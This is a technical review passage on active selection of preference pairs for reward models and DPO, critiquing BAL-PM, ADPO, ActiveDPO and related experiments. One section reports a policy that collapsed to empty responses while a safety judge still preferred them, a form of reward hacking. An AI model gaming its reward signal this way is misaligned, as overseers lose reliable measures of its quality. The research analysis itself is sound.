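Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried ensembles on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Their main model had 417 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They started each ensemble member from the same pretrained model, gave it a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network. To make the members differ more, they trained each one on a random half of the labelled pairs.

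For each label, they drew 16 pairs at random and used one of three rules to choose among them. The first rule chose the pair whose predicted probability varied most between members. This is close to BALD, but when the disagreement is small, the BALD score is about the variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, so BALD gives more weight to disagreement over pairs whose mean predicted probability $p$ is far from 50%. The second rule chose the pair whose predicted probability was nearest 50%. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a random member and chose the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. After 4,096 labels and with five random seeds, none of the three was significantly more accurate than random selection.

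To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions as the true preference probabilities. This let them compare an ensemble's real error on each pair with the disagreement between its members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

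Melo and colleagues agree that the uncertainty estimates were probably poor, but they also blame redundant batches. The second explanation doesn't fit the 2022 design very well, because choosing the best of 16 random pairs is much less likely to produce clusters of near-copies than taking the top 320 from a pool of 92,000. The test also had little room to show a gain. With all 92,858 training labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with human choices only 62% (±3 points) of the time, against 50% for guessing.

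Better Bayesian estimates don't guarantee a gain either. On control benchmarks, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) did better with actively chosen comparisons than all but one of the Bayesian alternatives, but no better than it did with randomly chosen comparisons.

### How BAL-PM works

Melo and colleagues kept the ensemble but made its members much smaller. Each member is an adapter, a network with hidden layers of 2,048 and 256 units that turns stored features from a frozen language model into a reward.

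Melo and colleagues then add a measure of how widely the chosen prompts are spread through the frozen model's feature space. They estimate entropy from the distances between nearest neighbours. A point whose neighbours are far away lies in a sparse region, so adding it increases the spread. The standard estimator would use only the prompts chosen so far, which are too few at first to show where the dense regions are. They therefore define each prompt's neighbourhood using the whole pool and count how many chosen prompts fall inside it.

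Let $D(x)$ be twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour, and $n(x)$ the number of chosen prompts within $D(x)/2$ of $x$. The score of a pair is

$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\Big[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d_X}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves like a logarithm for large counts. The bracket rewards prompts in sparse regions and penalizes prompts whose neighbours are already in the training set. The algorithm runs as follows:

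1. Pass every prompt and response through the frozen model once and store the last-layer vectors.
2. Calculate $D(x)$ for every prompt. These distances never change.
3. Train the ensemble from scratch on the labels so far and calculate $\hat U$ for every pair in the pool.
4. Count the chosen prompts in each neighbourhood.
5. Take the pair with the highest score and add 1 to $n(x)$ for every prompt whose neighbourhood contains the new one.
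6. Repeat step 5 until the batch has 320 pairs, then collect the labels and return to step 3.

In theory, $d_X$ is the dimension of the feature space, which is in the thousands. With a value that large, the penalty for a crowded neighbourhood would almost vanish. Melo and colleagues tuned $d_X$ as a hyperparameter and set it to 1, with $\beta = 0.01$. The bracket is therefore better understood as a tuned penalty on similar prompts than as a strict entropy estimate.

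With these settings, the first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. The example below scores the three pairs from the running example. It assumes $D(x) = 1$ for both prompts and no earlier choices nearby, and it uses invented uncertainty scores.

| Pair | Uncertainty | Score at first | Score after one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, manners | 0.040 | 0.046 | (chosen) |
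| Router, facts | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Cake, manners | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

BAL-PM picks the router-manners pair first. This raises the router prompt's count from 0 to 1, which lowers the router-facts pair's score by 0.01. The cake prompt is far from the router prompt, so its count stays at 0 and BAL-PM picks the cake-manners pair next. Both labels are therefore used on politeness, as they were under plain BALD. The update accounts for a repeated prompt but not for a repeated contrast between responses. The uncertainty scores might have reflected the repeated contrast, but they stay fixed until the batch is complete.

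### The experiments

Melo and colleagues used the same summary preferences as Gleave and Irving. The train split has 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with about 14,000 posts as prompts, so each post appears in six or seven pairs on average. They hid the labels, revealed 320 at random to start, and then ran 75 rounds of selection. They tested the resulting models on 50,719 other Reddit pairs and on 2,284 pairs of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (the CNN/DM set), which were unlike any of the training pairs. They measured the average log-likelihood of the human choices. Unlike accuracy, this score is best when a model predicts 70% for a response that 70% of people prefer.

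With a 7-billion-parameter base model and five random seeds, BAL-PM matched random selection on the Reddit test with 33% fewer labels. On the news summaries it needed 68% fewer. Plain BALD gave no benefit on Reddit, though it did help on the news summaries. BAL-PM also beat PowerBALD, SoftmaxBALD and SoftRankBALD on both tests. (The best $\beta$ for SoftmaxBALD was the largest value they tried, so a wider search might have improved that rule.)

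The Reddit saving barely changed with larger base models. It was between 31% and 33% with Llama 3 70B and with Mixtral-8x22B, which has about 140 billion parameters. BALD still gave no benefit, so better features alone don't seem to fix its problem. Both models are from 2024, and the task was still summarization.

Storing the features kept the computation modest. Computing them took a few hours with the 7-billion-parameter model or about four days with the larger ones, and each selection experiment then took about a day on one A100 GPU.

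With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM did as well as a model trained on the full dataset, a saving of nearly three quarters. Selection accounts for only part of that. If the 33% saving held at that point, random selection would have needed about 36,000 labels to do as well. The other 57,000 or so labels in the full dataset would then have hardly improved this kind of model, however a developer chose among them.

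All the methods also relied on a validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs, which Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as $\beta$. That is more pairs than BAL-PM selected for labelling in the whole experiment. Random selection used the same set for early stopping, so the comparison with it isn't biased, but a developer who starts without labels would have to manage with a much smaller validation set.

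The results also don't establish that the saving carries over to a language model trained against the reward. Melo and colleagues cite earlier work linking lower validation loss to better policies, and they found a strong correlation between the two in a small simulation where prompts and responses were single numbers. They left a test on real text to future work.

### What the repeated prompts explain

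Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Some Reddit posts appeared more than ten times in BALD's first batch. Nearly every BAL-PM batch contained only distinct prompts until the method had used up most of the posts. Melo and colleagues take this as evidence that BAL-PM prevents redundant choices.

Prompt variety explains the advantage over BALD better than the advantage over random selection. If the pairs are spread evenly over the prompts, a random batch of 320 should contain about 316 distinct prompts, which leaves little room for improvement within a batch. Repeats accumulate across batches. After 10,000 labels, random selection would have covered about 7,400 prompts, while a rule that never repeated a prompt could have covered 10,000.

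Repeated prompts aren't necessarily redundant either, as the two router pairs show. Melo and colleagues counted prompts but did not measure how similar the contrasts were.

An obvious control would be to choose posts at random, label one random pair for each, and return to a post only after covering all the others. This costs nothing to compute and needs no ensemble. Melo and colleagues did not include it. Their closest test is an ablation, in which they removed one part of the method at a time:

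- Without the entropy term, the method is essentially BALD, and it did worse.
- Without the uncertainty term, it chooses by prompt alone, and it also did worse than the full method.
- With total uncertainty in place of epistemic uncertainty, it did much worse. They put this down to the noise in preference labels.
- With an entropy estimate that ignored the pool, it needed more labels on Reddit (the pool-based version saved about 20%) but did equally well on the news summaries.

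The second result is evidence that disagreement between models helps beyond prompt variety alone, although Melo and colleagues show it only as curves and don't report the size of the gap. Choosing by entropy alone also differs from the simple control, which picks distinct posts at random. Entropy favours posts in sparse regions, which may be unusual, whereas randomly chosen posts would resemble the test set more closely. The simple control might therefore come closer to BAL-PM than the entropy-only ablation did.

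BAL-PM also beat several other selection rules. One chose prompts similar to those already labelled and did poorly, as expected. Others used the base model's perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model), extreme predicted rewards, or disagreement between copies of a network with random units switched off. Adding BAL-PM's entropy term to the last two rules improved both, so the benefit of varied prompts doesn't depend on one way of measuring uncertainty.

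The balance between the two terms doesn't need precise tuning. Values of $\beta$ ten times larger or smaller than 0.01 still worked well, while values 100 times larger or smaller did noticeably worse. The entropy term counts for more in early batches and then declines as the method uses up unfamiliar prompts, so the ensemble's estimates have more influence on later selections. This is convenient because those estimates are least reliable early on, when the ensemble has few labels.

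### Nonsensical prompts and later work

Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM might give high scores to nonsensical prompts. They compare this to the noisy-TV problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for seeing new things can get stuck watching static. If the base model places all nonsense in one small region, the counts there rise quickly and BAL-PM starts choosing prompts elsewhere. But if the model scatters nonsense widely, each nonsensical prompt has distant neighbours and a count near zero. A prompt with a neighbourhood ten times wider than usual gains 0.023, more than twice the penalty for one chosen neighbour, and choosing it barely lowers the scores of other nonsense.

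The uncertainty term offers limited protection against gibberish prompts, since adapters trained on ordinary posts may also disagree about them. Melo and colleagues expect better language models to reduce the problem. That seems uncertain, because a better model may also distinguish more finely between strings that no user would write. Filtering the pool or capping $D(x)$ would be a more direct fix. Their Reddit pool came from a curated dataset, so the experiments are weak evidence of how BAL-PM would handle raw user prompts.

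Later researchers have cited BAL-PM more than they have tested it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses active learning to generate preference data, cites it as earlier work on reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhao and Jun included it among the rules they compared, so there is no direct comparison with D-optimal selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no gain from active selection with newer models, but it tested only one strategy, based on entropy and reward margins, and left diversity-based methods to future work.

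## Choosing pairs for DPO by the gradients of its implicit reward

BAL-PM and the methods before it choose which pairs to label for training a reward model, which is separate from the language model it will later train. DPO has no separate reward model. Its implicit reward comes from token probabilities, so there is no last layer whose features determine the score. Instead, the policy provides an implicit reward gap and a gradient feature for each pair. An early method for DPO used only the reward gap.

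### Ranking by the implicit reward gap

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, collected labels in batches of 128. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random and generate two responses to each with the current policy.
2. Score the pairs and keep the 128 with the highest scores.
3. Ask GPT-4 which response in each pair is better.
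4. Reset the policy to its starting weights and train it with DPO on all the labels so far.

They tried two scores, predictive entropy and the size of the implicit reward gap, $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$. Predictive entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over eight sampled responses, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. It also tends to favour prompts that call for long answers, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A combined rule starts with four or eight times as many prompts, keeps those with the highest entropy, and ranks the resulting pairs by their gaps.

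Favouring large gaps selects pairs whose outcome the policy already predicts with confidence, whereas most earlier rules do the opposite. Muldrew and colleagues justify this with the gradient of the DPO loss, which multiplies a pair's gradient feature by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. They want to find the policy's confident mistakes, because with a gap of 3 this weight is 0.95 if GPT-4's label contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.05 if it agrees. But a pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 whatever its label, so even if the policy were wrong about half of the large-gap pairs, their average weight would be no higher. Large gaps may instead help because two responses with very different implicit rewards usually differ a lot, so their gradient feature tends to be long.

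The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's output. When the task was to continue movie reviews positively, GPT-4 compared that output with the initial model's, and when it was to summarize Reddit posts, with a human-written summary.

| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
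| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

These are averages over nine random seeds, with standard errors between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The gap rule helped on both tasks, but adding entropy to it helped only on reviews. Muldrew and colleagues checked the chosen batches and found that the gap rule had picked many pairs on which the policy was confidently wrong. Their models had about 800 million parameters, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* found negligible gains from this kind of selection with newer models.

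After the first 128 labels, the rules were indistinguishable. This is expected because the policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so every log-ratio and every gap is initially zero and the ranking is arbitrary.

In later rounds, the gap rule can keep choosing pairs that test the same contrast. Suppose a label on the router-manners pair has taught the policy to prefer polite answers. The cake-manners pair now has a large gap and the router-facts pair still has almost none, so the rule picks the cake pair and tests politeness again. Muldrew and colleagues left diversity within a batch to future work. Gradient features can show that two pairs test the same contrast, which a single number like the gap can't, and they differ between contrasts even in the first round. For example, if a policy has one parameter for politeness and one for correctness, both manners pairs have the gradient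 feature $\beta(1,0)$ and the facts pair has $\beta(0,1)$.

### A linear policy on the last layer

That two-parameter policy is an example of what Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, call a log-linear policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x,y)^\top \theta\big).$$

The normalizer cancels as before, so the implicit reward gap is $\beta(z^\top\theta - b)$, where $z$ is the pair's difference vector and $b$ is the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy. DPO becomes logistic regression with a known offset, and its information matrix is

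$$H = \gamma I + \beta^2 \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

This is the matrix for a linear reward model, apart from the factor $\beta^2$ and the effect of the offset on $p_i$. The term $\gamma I$, with a small positive $\gamma$, makes the matrix invertible from the start.

Real language models are not log-linear in this sense. They generate one token at a time, each from the hidden state at its position, so the exact gradient for the output layer has a separate block for every token in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the gradient has 524 million entries. Kveton and colleagues replace this gradient with the last-layer embedding of the prompt and response together. The embedding is far smaller, but a model trained to predict text uses its final state to predict what comes after the response, so that state may not record how probable the response was.

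Their algorithm, ADPO, repeatedly labels the pair with the highest weighted novelty score and adds it to $H$. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* uses the same name for a different method, which matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels.) To save time in the experiments, Kveton and colleagues refit the policy only after 2, 4, 8, 16 labels and so on, and score only 256 random candidates for each choice. The predictions $p_i$ therefore stay fixed between, for example, the 2,048th and 4,096th labels, but $H$ still changes with every choice, which lowers the scores of pairs that repeat earlier contrasts.

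A second version, ADPO+, is for developers who already have every label and want a smaller training set to save computation. It estimates $p_i$ from the full labelled dataset. Its results show what ADPO could gain from better predictions, but they aren't evidence that the method needs fewer labels.

Kveton and colleagues aim to minimize the largest error in the implicit reward gap over all pairs in the pool. With $\hat\theta$ for the fitted parameters and $\theta_*$ for the ones that DPO would learn from unlimited labels, the error on one pair (leaving out the factor $\beta$) satisfies

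$$|z^\top(\hat\theta - \theta_*)| \le \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top H (\hat\theta-\theta_*)}.$$

The first factor is the square root of the pair's unweighted novelty score. With $d$ features and $n$ labels, this factor shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, while the second is of order $\sqrt d$. The largest error is therefore at most about $d/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so halving this bound takes four times as many labels.

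The bound is too loose to be useful at the scale of the language-model experiments. With 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, $d/\sqrt n$ is 64, but the error can't exceed 2 even without any labels, because the proof assumes that the difference vectors and the parameter vectors have length at most 1. By this rough calculation, the bound would fall below 2 only with more than about 4 million labels.

The proof also requires a diverse pool, because ADPO labels each pair at most once. If a pool contains thousands of manners pairs and one facts pair, ADPO gets only one noisy label about correctness, and the error in that direction stops falling. Kveton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the best remaining candidate always scores within a constant factor of the highest score in the whole pool, including used pairs. They don't derive an upper limit for that factor. Zhao and Jun class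 the result as a worst-case guarantee on the estimated gaps, so one badly estimated pair can determine the guarantee, even if that pair's winner is already clear.

Kveton and colleagues first tested the method on preferences simulated from image datasets, with 384 features and a pool of 65,536 pairs. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labels to reduce the largest error to the level random selection reached with 32,768. ADPO did at least as well on this measure as random selection, the gap rule and APO, which scores pairs by novelty without the $p(1-p)$ weights. With larger budgets, ADPO also beat all three on average error and the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

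The results on text were less clear. The pool had 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a public preference dataset, with two responses each. The policies were Phi-3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. ADPO+ gave the best likelihood and the largest average margin for preferred responses. ADPO was among the top three of five methods at larger budgets. No method was clearly the most accurate. Kveton and colleagues suspect that many of the responses were of similar quality.

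The design also limited how much the methods' results could differ. At the largest budget, each method labelled 4,096 of the 5,000 pairs, so any two selections shared at least 3,192. The accuracy formula averages over the whole pool, including the pairs used for training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well the policies would rank responses to new prompts.

### ActiveDPO's error bound

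Lin and colleagues presented ActiveDPO at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It uses gradients of the implicit reward instead of last-layer features, so it doesn't assume a linear reward. For parameters $\theta$ close to some starting point $\theta_0$,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) \approx \hat r_{\theta_0}(x,y) + \nabla \hat r_{\theta_0}(x,y)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Under this approximation, the reward gap changes linearly with the parameters, and the gradient feature $g$ takes the place of the difference vector. If $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the labelled pairs, plus a multiple of the identity matrix, the bound has the form

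$$|\text{estimated gap} - \text{true gap}| \le \nu\,\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g} + \varepsilon.$$

The factor $\nu$ is the same for every pair, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for the error of the linear approximation. ActiveDPO labels the pair with the largest $g^\top V^{-1} g$, where the guarantee is weakest, though the actual error may be larger for another pair.

The proof applies under these conditions:

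- Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1.
- The reward is a fully connected network, with very wide layers.
- Training includes a penalty for moving away from the initial weights.
- Every input vector has length 1, and its second half repeats its first half.

Width matters because training a very wide network changes each weight so little that the network's gradients stay almost constant. Neural tangent kernel theory describes this regime. The approximation error shrinks roughly as the width to the power −1/6, so halving the error requires a network 64 times wider.

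Language models are transformers, not fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues train them with the ordinary DPO loss, without the penalty. They cite a proof that the kernel built from gradients also stays nearly constant in very wide transformers. No proof shows that a trained transformer's predictions follow that kernel, so they rely on experiments for this claim. Another reason to doubt that the theory fits these models is that ActiveDPO recomputes the gradients of old pairs in every round. If the theory described the models closely, the gradients would barely change and this step would be unnecessary.

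Lin and colleagues criticize the gap rule for measuring only the policy's current confidence. They call their own criterion forward-looking because a gradient shows how training would change the parameters. But ActiveDPO does not account for how the size of an update depends on the policy's prediction, so it can select a pair for labeling even when the policy already predicts the outcome correctly. ADPO accounts for both a pair's direction and its predicted outcome, but only at the last layer.

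### Compressing gradients to 8,192 numbers

To make gradient features practical, Lin and colleagues first reduce the number of trainable parameters with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin trainable matrices. At the rank of 128 that they use, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 1 million trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Lin and colleagues say LoRA gradients are 1% to 2% of the full model's size, which is still 70 to 140 million numbers per response for a model with 7 billion parameters.

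They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix with 8,192 rows. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection approximately preserves inner products. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the typical error is $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or about 0.011. The matrix $V$ then has 67 million entries, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte at four bytes each. In their tests, fewer dimensions gave worse policies, and more than 8,192 gave no improvement.

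Three gradients per prompt are enough to build the gradient features for all three pairs of its responses. If $g_{12}$ is the feature for responses 1 and 2, and so on, then $g_{13} = g_{12} + g_{23}$. Once ActiveDPO has chosen two of the three pairs, the third therefore lies entirely in directions it has already measured. ActiveDPO adds each pair to $V$ before choosing the next, so the third pair's score falls even within the same batch. A penalty on repeated prompts would also have discouraged the second pair, even though that pair may test a different contrast.

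### Length and normalization

Lin and colleagues rescale gradients to norm 1 to remove the effect of response length, but they describe that effect inconsistently. They cite earlier work in which longer texts had smaller gradients when they introduce the step, but when discussing their experiments, they write that longer responses tend to have larger gradients.

The two accounts may describe different quantities. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and so is its gradient:

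$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the token gradients have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum over $T$ tokens has a length of about $\sqrt T$, which is 10 for a response of 100 tokens and 20 for one of 400. The earlier work concerns instruction tuning, where the loss is usually averaged over tokens. Averaging divides the sum by $T$, so the lengths become 0.1 and 0.05, and the longer response has the shorter gradient. The implicit reward uses the sum, so the second account probably applies to ActiveDPO, unless the code averages over tokens. Comparing the lengths of the responses chosen with and without rescaling would show which account is correct.

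Rescaling consistently improved the results for Gemma-2B on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. It made little difference on Reddit summaries, which vary less in length. These results are consistent with a length bias but don't show whether it favors longer or shorter responses.

Rescaling the gradients of two responses before subtracting them can also change the direction of their difference. Suppose the gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Training on a label moves the parameters along their difference, (3, −1). If each gradient is first rescaled to length 1, the difference becomes (1, −1), which points in a different direction. Rescaling the difference instead would keep its direction, but two nearly identical responses would then get a vector as long as that of two sharply contrasting ones. Lin and colleagues don't specify which they do, and their error bound covers neither because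 it is for raw gradients.

### Inverting a matrix with few labels

Labels are even scarcer relative to features here than in a reward model's last layer. After ten rounds, $V$ is a sum of 500 outer products in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so it has no inverse without an extra term such as $\lambda I$. *ActiveDPO* includes such a term in its appendix but not in the main text's formula, and it doesn't report the value of $\lambda$ used in the experiments.

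A random vector would have on average 94% of its squared length outside the span of the 500 labelled pairs' gradients, so it would look almost entirely new. Real gradients overlap much more, but each pair's gradient probably still has a component of its own that reflects the pair's wording.

Suppose a developer has labelled 40 politeness pairs and one correctness pair. The table gives the novelty scores of three candidate pairs. All the labelled and candidate pairs have vectors of length 1. One candidate repeats the correctness contrast exactly. Another is a politeness pair with unusual wording, with 91% of its squared length along politeness and 9% in a direction that no labelled pair has. The last tests a completely new contrast.

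| How the matrix becomes invertible | Correctness again | Manners, unusual wording | New contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 9.02 | 100 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 0.0099 | 0.0074 | 0.0100 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, odd wording alone can rank a 41st politeness label above a second correctness label. With $\lambda = 1$, the correctness label ranks higher. With $\lambda = 100$, the 41 existing labels barely affect the scores. The pseudo-inverse, a common substitute when a matrix has no inverse, ignores every direction that has no information, so a completely new contrast scores zero and the rule favors repeats.

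ADPO has the same problem when the features outnumber the labels, and there the balance also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, one label on a difference vector of length 1 adds at most 0.0025 to $H$. If $\gamma = 1$, halving the novelty score in a direction takes at least 400 labels in that direction, so ADPO would hardly discourage repetition within a normal labeling budget.

### ActiveDPO's experiments

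Lin and colleagues tested their method with Llama-2-7B (2023), Gemma-2B (2024) and Qwen3-4B on the Reddit summaries and WebGPT. After initial fine-tuning on each task, the current policy generated new responses in every round to form the 3,000 candidate pairs. A selection rule chose 50 of them, and they trained the policy with DPO for four epochs. They compared their rule with random selection, APO and Muldrew and colleagues' method.

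Existing datasets contain no human labels for newly generated responses, so Lin and colleagues labeled them with publicly available reward models trained on human preferences. They then used the same models to score the trained policies' responses to 100 prompts. They report that ActiveDPO's policies consistently earned higher average rewards than those of the other methods, though they show this as curves without a table of scores. ActiveDPO also generally had the highest win rate against the initial model in the last few rounds.

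The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final responses for every method, so the results are evidence that ActiveDPO learns a reward model's preferences from fewer labels, but weaker evidence that it does the same for people's preferences. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the policy that learns this bias fastest gets the highest score. Using human judges or a separately trained reward model to score the final responses would have reduced this problem, which also affects Muldrew and colleagues' experiments because GPT-4 both chose the winners and judged the results. Human annotators also disagree with one another, whereas a reward model always scores the same pair the same way. Since ActiveDPO has no term for predicted noise, it may lose more of its advantage with human annotators than a weighted rule would.

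The comparison with APO has another flaw. Lin and colleagues write that only the selection rule differed between methods, but according to a footnote, their version of APO didn't generate new responses in each round. Some of ActiveDPO's lead over APO could therefore come from fresher responses. Lin and colleagues also didn't run ADPO, or any other rule that applies last-layer features to the new responses. Such a test would show whether full gradients are worth the extra backward passes.

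Muldrew and colleagues' method did well with Gemma. With Llama-2, it did worse than random selection, despite a good first round on both datasets. Lin and colleagues suggest that large gaps in implicit reward help at first, when many of the policy's predictions are wrong, and stop helping once most are right. This could explain the later rounds with Llama-2. But the policy still equals the reference when the first batch is chosen, so every gap is zero and an early lead would have to come from the entropy step or from chance.

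The test in which two versions of Gemma-2B needed different preference data doesn't show that choosing such data requires gradients. Each version was fine-tuned on a different kind of text, and Lin and colleagues suggest that each needed preference data to fill in what its fine-tuning had left out. A developer who knows what a model was fine-tuned on could try to fill that gap by picking prompts unlike the fine-tuning text.

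In at least one setting, ActiveDPO performed about as well as the other methods after the last round. Lin and colleagues attribute this to model size. They say that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, and they expect the same on very noisy datasets. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters.

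## Tests against random selection with recent models

If selection rules perform more alike on stronger models, as Lin and colleagues suggest, random selection should be hard to beat on those models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests this for DPO with four open-weight models of up to 7 billion parameters. It compares random selection with one active rule, which favors uncertain prompts and large reward gaps. The rule doesn't use hidden states or gradients, or compare chosen pairs with one another, so the results are evidence about uncertainty, not about diversity in representation space.

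### An uncertainty rule in online DPO

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch on preferred responses and kept a copy of each as the reference policy. They then ran online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses during training and a judge model labels the chosen pairs. The loop resembles Muldrew and colleagues', except that the policy continues from its current weights after each round instead of starting again. They chose pairs either at random or by a rule nearly identical to Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which filters prompts by entropy and then ranks pairs by implicit reward gap.

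The tests used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness and helpfulness, both from Anthropic's data, and for general instruction following, from the UltraFeedback dataset. The judges were a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a safety model (Beaver-7B), a strong reward model (Skywork) and three sizes of GPT-5. Each run made 625 updates, with 64 pairs per update. The listed settings suggest that each label was used in four updates, which would mean about 10,000 labels per run.

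The main score was how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the reference's. The table gives the averages over three seeds for every run with a GPT-5 judge.

| Setting and policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
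| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

The researchers call the active rule's improvements negligible, but active selection lost to random selection in all six of these comparisons and left Qwen2.5-7B about level with the model it started from. Across all 27 comparisons in the three settings, random selection had the higher win rate in 17.

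### Win rates that rise as the model gets worse

The researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In some runs, the win rate rose while accuracy collapsed. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness with Beaver-7B as the judge, began with responses of about 206 characters. After 300 updates, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and after 500 all of them were. Beaver-7B still scored this policy's responses above the reference's more than 70% of the time, presumably because an empty response contains nothing harmful. In another run, Llama-3.2-3B, trained with DeBERTa, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

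Averaging makes such collapses look like gradual decline. With random selection and Beaver-7B, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9. One run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed would give these figures.

The active rule seemed to prevent this on the harmlessness task, where the same model's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The researchers suggest that filtering makes training more stable in fragile settings. But on UltraFeedback, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three of nine settings with the active rule, and in three of nine with random selection. With three seeds per setting, one unlucky run can determine which rule looks safer.

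The researchers describe separate models for labelling and evaluation in one place, but elsewhere they define the win rate by the judge used in each setting, and they used the GPT-5 models for both jobs. A shared judge was a reason to discount ActiveDPO's lead, but it can't explain why the active rule lost here, because a rule that learned faster from each label should also have benefited from a shared judge.

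### Which explanations extend to diversity

*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the result partly to the candidate pool. The current policy writes the candidates, so they are all relevant to its present behaviour, and a random sample provides what the researchers call "cheap diversity". If a random batch already covers the important contrasts, methods that select for variety in representation space could gain little. But the researchers did not measure how varied the candidates were. The current policy's responses can still differ mostly in tone, like those in the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined. Random selection would then reproduce that imbalance, and a diversity method could correct it.

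Another explanation is that pretraining has already taught these models most of what they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style and no selection rule, diversity-based or otherwise, has much room to improve results. But this would explain ties better than it explains the results in the table. If Qwen3-1.7B had little left to learn, the choice of training pairs shouldn't have left it 19 points behind with GPT-5-mini. The active rule seems to have chosen worse pairs than random selection would.

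One possible reason is that selecting pairs with large gaps can mean repeatedly choosing a contrast the policy has already learned. A diversity method is designed to avoid this, so the explanation wouldn't apply to it.

The argument about computing time does apply here, at least in part. On an H200 GPU, one cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. Diversity methods also need a pool larger than the batch. As with ActiveDPO's gradients, the extra time is easier to justify when experts supply the labels than when a reward model does.

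### Choosing two answers from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports much larger gains from active selection, using a very different pool. The researchers keep every prompt and generate 30 responses to each, one from each of 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The selection rule then picks two of the 30 responses for labelling. Every rule therefore covers the same prompts, so any difference in results comes from the choice of responses.

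The uncertainty estimates come from 20 small networks, much like BAL-PM's adapters, on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model. The average of the 20 rewards is the reward estimate, and adding or subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation gives an upper or lower bound.

Two penalties in the training loss make the spread between networks a better measure of uncertainty. Two networks could agree on every pair while one scores every response 10 points higher, and this difference would look like uncertainty. The first penalty, on the sum of each pair's two rewards, keeps the scores centred on zero. The second holds each network near its own random starting weights so that the networks don't become too similar, as Gleave and Irving suspected theirs were.

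The two new rules are DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) and DeltaUCB. Both look for a good response and a bad one, following Geng and colleagues' hypothesis that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Suppose the ensemble gives four answers to the router question these bounds:

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1.7 | 2.3 |
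| Correct and rude | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Unusual method | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | −1.7 | −1.3 |

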